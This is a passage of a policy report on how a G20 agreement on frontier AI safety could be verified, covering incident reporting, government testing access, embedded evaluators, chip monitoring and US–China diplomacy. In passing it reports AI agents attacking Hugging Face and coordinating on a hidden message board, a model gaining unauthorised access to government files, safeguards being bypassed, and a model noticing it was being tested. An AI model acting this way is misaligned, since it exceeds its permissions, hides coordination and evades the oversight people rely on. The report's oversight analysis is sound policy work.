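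Governments are harder to check because they supply most of the evidence about themselves. Peer review can reveal that a law was never passed or that an office has no staff, but a government that wants to protect its leading AI company can pressure its own testing institute and regulators. Other members therefore need some evidence that the government doesn't control.

Victims can provide some of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Reviewers could list the incidents that victims found for themselves and count how many the developer's government had also passed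 on. If victims found ten and the government had passed on six, the official channel probably catches about 60% of the incidents that reach outsiders. This rough estimate would not cover incidents that never leave a laboratory.

### Reports and whistleblowers

Published reports are the least intrusive evidence, and they can be frank. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain material that is very alarming or embarrassing for the companies. But he doesn't know how a law could specify reports that are hard for companies to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps a separate safety policy. An outsider can't easily tell which document the staff follow, though having two doesn't prove bad faith, since lawyers write cautiously.

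A company can tell a regulator more than it tells the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European Union's reporting duty helps regulators learn of dangers they would not have known to look for, although what must be reported depends on how a serious incident is defined. Because the company decides what to include, its reports expose few secrets but can easily leave out the most important fact.

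An employee can reveal, for example, that a manager cut a test short to meet a launch date. But most employees see only their own part of the work, and many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

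A protected whistleblowing channel lets an employee take evidence to an official who must keep trade secrets, instead of to a newspaper. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. Whistleblowing will work less well in G20 countries without independent courts, where an engineer takes a much bigger risk by reporting. It may become less useful everywhere as AI models do more of the research, since fewer people will be present when something goes wrong.

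### Who gets to test the newest models?

A government institute can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. It may also have secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. The British and American institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that testers could get round its safeguards.

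Such a test can miss how the developer uses the model internally and any later changes to the model. The model may also behave unusually well during the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, with AISI among the outside evaluators, the model showed signs of noticing that the situation was artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for continuing evaluation because short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world.

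In 2026, AISI had the more basic problem of getting access to the models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it promotes for biology and cybersecurity, without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

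Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relayed a Financial Times report. They had some reason to suspect it, because in June the American government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after officials discovered a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 in the United States and abroad.

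An American request later that month is better documented. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* noted that both companies had launched new models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Waiting for the American tests could therefore mean that AISI tested models customers were already using.

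A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before allies received them. The concern is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before others learn of the flaws. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month, so either the American testers had already finished testing Astra or the policy was newer than the official suggested. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

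The MPs' report concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, and listed the lack of legal powers to demand access as another gap. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted by mitk.am, said a voluntary arrangement would be hard to defend at home if leading companies stopped cooperating. A British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that wouldn't let AISI require tests of a model like Mythos 5.1 that only American organisations could use.

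A G20 agreement could let the developer's own government test a model first for a fixed time. American testers might have two weeks before Britain's AISI received the model. This would meet Washington's stated concern without letting a short wait become permanent exclusion. If a model were too dangerous to share, British scientists could agree on the test method beforehand and watch the Americans run the tests. They would learn less than by running the tests themselves, but much more than from a public announcement of the results.

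### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

An auditor compares a company's records with the standard. For instance, they could pick 50 security alerts at random and check how long staff took to respond to each. This can expose a rule that staff don't follow, but it misses any alert that nobody logged. The records also show where a company's defences are weak, so a careless auditor could help a thief. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

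Embedded evaluators go further, because they work inside the company and see much of what employees see. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer permanently admit a team of them. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to the way supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks.

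The Hugging Face attack shows the advantage of having access to test logs. An institute that received only the finished model would have learned nothing about the message board where OpenAI's agents were talking to each other. An evaluator with access to the logs could have found the board if they had looked in the right place in time.

Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models' underlying network.

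Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The stakes will sometimes justify it, because a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would make monitors that rely on written reasoning much less useful. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

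METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. Readers can't see that text, so they still have to decide which side to believe. A G20 standard could improve on this arrangement by letting a cleared official who works for neither side read the full text and settle the dispute.

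Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told the agency that the information companies most want to protect can also help reviewers judge a model's risks. METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access. These are sensible terms for any future standard. Private interviews would also give nervous employees a safer way to speak.

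Most outside evaluators get much less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice. Mowshowitz, who praised the original commitment, thinks developers have not delivered fully employee-like access, partly because it is expensive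 and they have secrets to protect. Both criticisms are fair, but having six people who can open the logs is still much better than having none.

Progress at OpenAI is less clear. Its head, Sam Altman, promised in September to admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But there seems to be no comparable public account of a team working there. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September recommends similar steps but is voluntary.

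### From a promise to a legal duty

Amodei (2026) wants American law to require embedded evaluators. They are one of five principles for legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. The risk assessments would cover models that a company trains or uses internally, and state agencies or licensed private testers would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block a model's training or use under some conditions.

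The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to better protect the weights and improve the model's behaviour.

A waiting period would be almost impossible to check from outside, because the public doesn't know when a developer finishes training a model or starts using it for research. Embedded evaluators could read both dates in the company's records. But a developer could keep training the model slightly so that the wait never officially began, or use a nearly identical earlier version in the meantime. The law would have to define when training ends and which versions count as the same model.

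### Watching the computers

The checks described so far depend on people and paperwork, so a determined government could fake them, but it would find the computers harder to hide. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images, power use and chip sales can reveal large data centres, but not what the chips inside are calculating.

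Yonadav Shavit described a way to check whether developers follow rules on training AI models in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't train a forbidden model on chips that nobody knew about.

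Such a system could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size, but not whether the developer tested its sandbox properly or reported an incident. Even telling training from ordinary use is getting harder, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors might also learn a model's design, a customer's data or the purpose of a military computer, unless the equipment revealed only whether the developer had kept the rule.

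*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeats one method may still be caught by another. But some of this technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested against attack.

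Few people are working on verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had about 15 full-time engineers on the problem and had spent less than £15 million on technical research aimed at international agreements. Milton discloses that he runs a Sheffield company that develops verification tools, so his call for British funding deserves some skepticism. Still, if the field is anywhere near that small, a government could speed it up cheaply.

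Milton suggests that AISI start by reviewing existing pilot projects and giving their engineers feedback. More ambitiously, it could attack the prototypes, for example by trying to disguise training as ordinary use. He also notes that around 1990 the British government held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. It could do the same now in British data centres and invite other G20 members to watch.

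An agreement between rivals would need more than a working prototype. China and the United States would hardly trust each other's sealed devices in their data centres, so engineers from both countries would have to examine the design and take random samples apart. Chips already in use would need new equipment or replacement. This would probably take years, even with generous funding.

### How much certainty is enough?

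Members need more certainty that the standards are kept when a single hidden breach could do more harm. Suppose each breach has a 20% chance of being discovered, independent of the others. A developer that hides an incident every month for a year has a 93% chance of being caught at least once. But a state that needs only one secret training run to gain a decisive lead has an 80% chance of going undetected.

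Weak checking also requires heavier penalties. In the earlier example of two states, a penalty above 3 was enough to deter carelessness because everyone could see who was careless. If the chance of discovery were only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 15. At 75%, it would have to exceed 4.

A modest compact on drills and incident reports can therefore work with imperfect checks. If a developer skips a drill and nobody notices, an inspector can catch it at the next one, and the other members will have lost little. Members would need to detect violations of a limit on development quickly and with much more certainty, because a rival that learns of a secret training run a year late may be unable to catch up. A false alarm could also do great damage if it led a state to abandon the limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the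 American congressman Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. An international version of that ban would need at least as much certainty.

| Promise | Best available check | When it could start | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government keeps an office for incident reports | Foreign reviewers send it a test report at night | Now | Whether the office acts on a real report |
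| A developer holds drills and tests its sandbox | An auditor runs a surprise drill | Now | Test environments the auditor doesn't know about |
| A developer reports serious incidents | Evaluators read the logs, and reviewers ask victims | Now, where companies admit evaluators | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| A developer waits before using a new model for research | Evaluators read training and usage records | Within a year or two, if the law defines the terms | Copies that run elsewhere |
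| No training run exceeds an agreed size | Inspectors combine chip monitoring with several other methods | After years of development | Hidden chips, or smaller runs that achieve the same result |

Military computers are also a bigger problem for a limit on training than for the more modest promises, because governments will probably refuse to let foreigners inspect them. An agreement on incident reports could exempt them and still cover most of what commercial developers do. But if a limit on training exempted them, a government could evade it by moving the forbidden run to a military site.

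## Would the United States and China take part, and what could others do without them?

The United States and China would probably sign a modest G20 text on AI safety, since both endorsed the Carolina Principles, but neither has offered to let foreigners inspect its developers. Other governments have begun to organise without them, but nearly every company they want to restrain is American or Chinese.

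### What Washington objects to

Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September he posted that the only guardrails AI needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Associated Press reported. Burnham calls his four points "guardrails", a word Trump would probably find very unwelcome.

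At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump also said that "we have to watch it" and "be careful". Fox News reported after his talks there with Xi Jinping that Trump said both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

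The administration has controlled AI quite tightly when it could act alone. In June it temporarily barred foreigners from some of Anthropic's models, and in September it asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished. It lifted the second restriction on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Washington therefore seems to object mainly to other governments having a say. If that is right, it is much more likely to accept a clause that tells each government to check its own developers than one that gives a foreign institute a right of access.

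On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no authority enforces it. Still, an external auditor is a version of Burnham's third guardrail, independent checking. Britain could propose that other governments ask the same of their own companies and that the auditors use common methods. Trump could then present the result as an American idea that other countries had copied, which might matter more to him than the details.

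The United States also has an existing testing body that could take part, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is the counterpart of AISI but has about an eighth of the budget, so it would struggle to do an equal share of the work. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100.

American politics may also shift before the Manchester summit. Voters "battered" Trump's Republicans in the November midterm elections, in the words of The Economist. Some Democrats want far more than Burnham does. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump will still be president in November 2027, and Congress can't make him sign a G20 text.

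### What Beijing wants

China's aims are easier to fit into a G20 agreement, at least on paper. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out three subjects for talks with the United States after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. They are its reading of Beijing's priorities, not an official position. It says the two governments should first agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Second, they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Third, China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard.

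The second subject is surprisingly strict. Burnham's guardrails mention no consequence for failing to report, and the American government has not publicly offered one. Beijing might drop the idea, though, once negotiators ask what the consequence would be for China.

The third demand serves China's interests, since many developing countries would probably side with China against the United States. But it is also fair, because an escaped AI agent can break into a hospital's computers in a country that had no part in building the agent. Britain could meet much of this demand simply by giving countries without frontier developers places on the groups that choose test methods.

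None of the three subjects includes letting outsiders into Chinese laboratories. Aled Lloyd Owen, who works for a responsible-AI non-profit, told mitk.am that China was promoting relatively uncontroversial measures, and that other supporters of cooperation would find this increasingly hard to ignore. He also thought Burnham's call for standards let Xi show how isolated the American government was. China can show this just by supporting the compact in public, so its public support is weak evidence of what it would accept.

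Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that the state could go first if federal cooperation proved slow. Many leading American developers are based there, so it could be useful for Californian and Chinese officials to discuss how to define incidents. But California can't make a treaty with China, and Trump would probably object to anything that resembled one.

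### Did the November talks take place?

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of talks on AI in the United States in September. The White House then announced a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides use different names for it. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

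Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific leaders met on 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included the promise, and "major" and "involved" are open to interpretation. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

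The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the dialogue. The two governments set that round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the round as upcoming. There seems to be no public account of whether it took place or what the two governments decided.

The clearest result so far is the September agreement to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and didn't make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.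 That order makes sense because officials can't warn each other about incidents they haven't heard about.

The channel would be most valuable if one country mistook an accident for an attack. Suppose an American developer's agents escape during a test and get into the Chinese electricity grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American military. A quick call could help only if they believed it, and they might doubt it because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. American officials could make the call more believable by handing over technical evidence such as the agents' logs, though these might reveal how the developer tests its models.

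### Would a bilateral deal help the G20?

If the United States and China agreed on a scale for the severity of AI incidents, the other G20 members would have a strong reason to use it too, much as other countries adopted bank capital rules that Britain and the United States had settled first. The two governments could publish the scale and keep the incident warnings secret.

They could also leave everyone else out. If an American AI agent hacked a Brazilian hospital, that would not trigger a call between Washington and Beijing, and Brazil would have no hotline to use. Once the two governments had protected themselves from each other, they might see even less need for a wider agreement. China has a political reason to bring in more countries, but Trump has shown little interest in doing so.

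The United States and China may not have much of a deal to share. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could allow. The two governments still treat AI as a contest. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Four days later, Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

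This gives Britain a reason to ask for the definitions early rather than wait for something more ambitious. The United States and China lose little by publishing what they mean by an incident. They think they would lose much more by comparing the results of dangerous-capability tests, so the G20 shouldn't count on getting those results from them.

### Russia without Putin

The Economist asked Burnham whether he would invite Vladimir Putin to Manchester, and he answered "No". Sanctions will keep Putin away, and more junior officials will represent Russia. Trump, by contrast, met Putin during his Asian trip in November.

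Russia remains a member of the G20, and under the forum's practice junior officials can block a text as effectively as a president. Putin's absence alone needn't prevent agreement, since Russia accepted the declarations from the summits he missed in Bali, Delhi, Rio de Janeiro and Johannesburg. But the hosts of those summits had not publicly shut him out.

Russia has no leading frontier developer, so it would lose little by either accepting the compact or blocking it. It could withhold its consent until the other members softened their language on Ukraine, and it would have leverage because AI is what Burnham wants most from the summit. China might discourage this if it wanted the text to pass. If Russia still held out, Britain could take the compact out of the leaders' declaration and open it separately for signature. Russia couldn't stop other members from signing, but the agreement would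 then be among some G20 members, not from the G20 as a whole.

### The Norwegian and Finnish statement

Some governments have already signed a statement separately. On 21 September, during the annual gathering at the United Nations, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). The joint statement calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

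Reports differ on whether 20, 21 or 22 countries backed the statement. The published list has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the correct count at the launch was 20 countries and the Commission. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) likewise counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* apparently counted each name as a country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps by counting Finland twice. The list is still open, so it may have grown.

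Five of the 20 are G20 members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey. The United States had excluded South Africa from the G20 meetings of 2026, but ministers from the other four had endorsed the Carolina Principles earlier that month, which contain no plan for safety tests. A government can consistently support both if it sees untested frontier models as a gap in existing law. But supporting both suggests that at least these four endorsed the American text without being satisfied by it.

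The signatories chose no thresholds, and the statement has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Its main use is to identify governments that would support something stronger. Støre told Politico that he would welcome the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency taking up the subject, since both forums are more focused than the UN. Stubb personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open, plainly with Trump in mind, so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection.

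Britain did not sign. A person familiar with the government's thinking told mitk.am that Britain wanted international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. Britain, like the United States, had also refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

### Canada's coalitions and the Paris Call

Canada has been the most active G20 member apart from the United States, China and Britain. In October its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke at Chatham House, a London research institute, and called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology, according to the institute's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Chatham House thinks Britain should strengthen its own position by driving coordination among middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and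 China that have influence and technical capacity. It describes the September statement as a possible sign that these states are creating the networks they need.

"Like-minded" may be a difficult test to apply. The September signatories include Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which a coalition for democratic technology would presumably leave out. Democracies that already share intelligence could exchange sensitive test results, while the wider group of signatories could agree on incident forms and train evaluators.

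In November, Canada and five other countries signed Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of findings that are safe to share (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Burnham took part by video and offered AISI's expertise, but Britain wasn't among the countries listed at the launch.

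The lists of signatories show how little the two efforts overlap within the G20.

| G20 members | September call for control | November Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, South Africa, Turkey | Signed | Not listed |
| European Union | Commission president signed | Not listed |
| France | Not listed | Signed |
| The other 13 countries, including Britain, the United States, China, India and Japan | Not listed | Not listed |
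| African Union | Not listed | Not listed |

Japan's absence may reflect a disagreement over approach more than indifference. After the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that countries could oversee models differently, according to Libnanews. Britain could probably win Japan's support with a text that set the required result and let each country choose how to achieve it.

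The ten companies on the Paris list are its more promising signatories. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a coalition without the American government can still get promises from American developers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these promises. American law or a presidential order would also override them if it required the opposite, as Britain learned in September.

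### What leverage would a coalition have?

The other members' most obvious leverage is access to their markets. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have a larger economy than the United States, and developers that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres need customers in those markets. But if these members banned a leading model, they would also hurt their own companies, and Washington might retaliate, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax.

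The European Union has the most market power and perhaps the least desire for a new arrangement. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA. Partners could gain some of this power by copying the Act's reporting duties into their own laws, so that a developer would have one set of obligations across a very large market.

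Testing expertise gives the coalition something that developers want. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested one of the models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A favourable report from such testers could reassure foreign hospitals and banks. However, as the September restriction showed, AISI's influence on American companies depends partly on American permission.

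Chip-making equipment is other countries' strongest leverage, but also the hardest to use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their sale. If the Dutch government withheld the machines, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer long before an American developer that already had many chips had to stop training. The Netherlands would probably try this only in an extreme emergency.

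Countries that host data centres could set conditions too. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, is building very large data centres with American companies. It could require any developer that trains a frontier model there to report incidents and admit inspectors. Developers could move their training elsewhere, so host countries would have to agree on the same conditions to avoid undercutting each other.

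This leverage applies mainly to what developers sell, buy or host outside their own countries. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, Reuters reported. A coalition of middle powers could therefore influence how OpenAI treats its British customers, but would find it very hard to influence a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. That is a severe limit if the main worry is AI that improves itself inside a laboratory.

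### Small and strict, or broad and weak?

A small group of countries could agree on real duties quickly. For example, Britain could join the six Paris Call countries, and all seven could require developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours and pass a common test before selling a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised some of this in Paris and might comply. The agreement would protect the group's own citizens from some dangerous products, but the seven countries, only three of them in the G20, are a small market, so a developer might release its model there a few months late or not at all.

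A text that all G20 members could sign would cover the United States and China from the start. It would probably contain a common definition of an incident, a contact point in each country and a promise to share warnings "where appropriate", a qualifier that would let a government withhold almost any warning. Members could try to tighten the text later, but any one of them could block the attempt, and the G20's AI principles are no more precise now than in 2019.

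Whether to accept a weaker text to bring in the United States and China depends on the subject. Defining an incident is mostly a coordination problem, so a weak text is worth accepting if both countries agree to the definition. Testing duties are better set by a small group, because a test that a reluctant government has watered down may be worse than none, and the group can improve its test each year and let others join. The group should use the G20's definitions wherever they exist, so that countries joining later have less to change.

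A narrow subject also makes it easier for a small group to agree on strict rules. According to CNA, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for an international body that would cover only containment standards and a registry of incidents for models capable of cyberattacks. They want developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. A government could agree with LeCun and still support strict containment, because containment standards should prevent such failures.

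### Is Britain an honest broker?

Burnham told The Economist that he wanted Britain to be an honest broker between the United States and China, but admitted that finding a framework both could sign "feels challenging". Britain has done something similar before. Both countries signed the declaration from its first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. As Cavanaugh and Singer point out, Britain has since organised an international scientific report on AI safety, written by over 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. Britain's AISI does not sell AI models, and in September it published unflattering test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

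China still has good reasons to be sceptical. On the day Burnham offered to mediate, he also announced an AI partnership with the United States that is partly military. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes Britain as reliant on American technology, and reports anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn that technology off. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) calls these dependencies extremely deep. Britain's most important AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain also stayed out of the September statement to avoid annoying the White House, which gave Beijing another reason to doubt that Britain would ever side against Washington.

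Britain may also be losing the confidence of the middle powers. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who has represented the country in UN work on AI, feared that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordinating role if they could, mitk.am reported, and she did not think a British-led initiative could be very powerful at present. Burnham could argue that a broker shouldn't sign one side's petition before the talks begin, but this is less convincing because neutrality was not his government's reported reason for not signing.

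A broker doesn't have to be neutral, though. Norway, a NATO member, has mediated in many conflicts. The parties mainly need to believe that the broker reports accurately what the other side will accept and applies the same standard to both. Britain is better placed to earn that trust in testing than in diplomacy generally. AISI could test leading American and Chinese models by one published method and invite scientists from both countries to check its work. It could start with Chinese models that anyone can download, which it could test without Washington's permission.

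Britain could also share the job with Singapore, which signed the September statement, has good relations with both powers, and in 2025 brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore isn't a G20 member, but the host can invite it as a guest. Chinese officials might also speak more freely to a chair whose country had not just signed a military partnership with the United States.

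## How would it fit with existing international efforts?

A G20 agreement would join at least ten other international efforts on AI, some of which do parts of the job better than the G20 could. The United Nations has far more members, and the European Union can fine developers. Most of these efforts lack the backing of both the American and Chinese governments, so a G20 agreement would be most useful if it brought that backing to existing work.

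| Effort | What it produces | Who belongs | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly assessment of the evidence | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion and a summary | Open to all 193 UN members | None |
| International AI Safety Report | A yearly assessment focused on general-purpose AI | Over 100 experts, with advisers from more than 30 governments | None |
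| G7 Hiroshima process | A code of conduct, and company reports that the OECD publishes | The G7, and companies that volunteer | Voluntary |
| Evaluation network | Test methods and joint tests | Government institutes, with none from China among the founders | Advice |
| AI summits | Declarations and company promises | Different countries each time | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | European and other states that join | Binding on states that ratify it |
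| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for developers, and a guide to meeting them | 27 countries, but it covers any developer that sells there | Law, with fines |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training and cooperation, so far | 29 founding countries, led by China | No known duties for developers |
| ISO/IEC | Technical standards | National standards bodies | Voluntary until a law or contract requires them |

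### The United Nations

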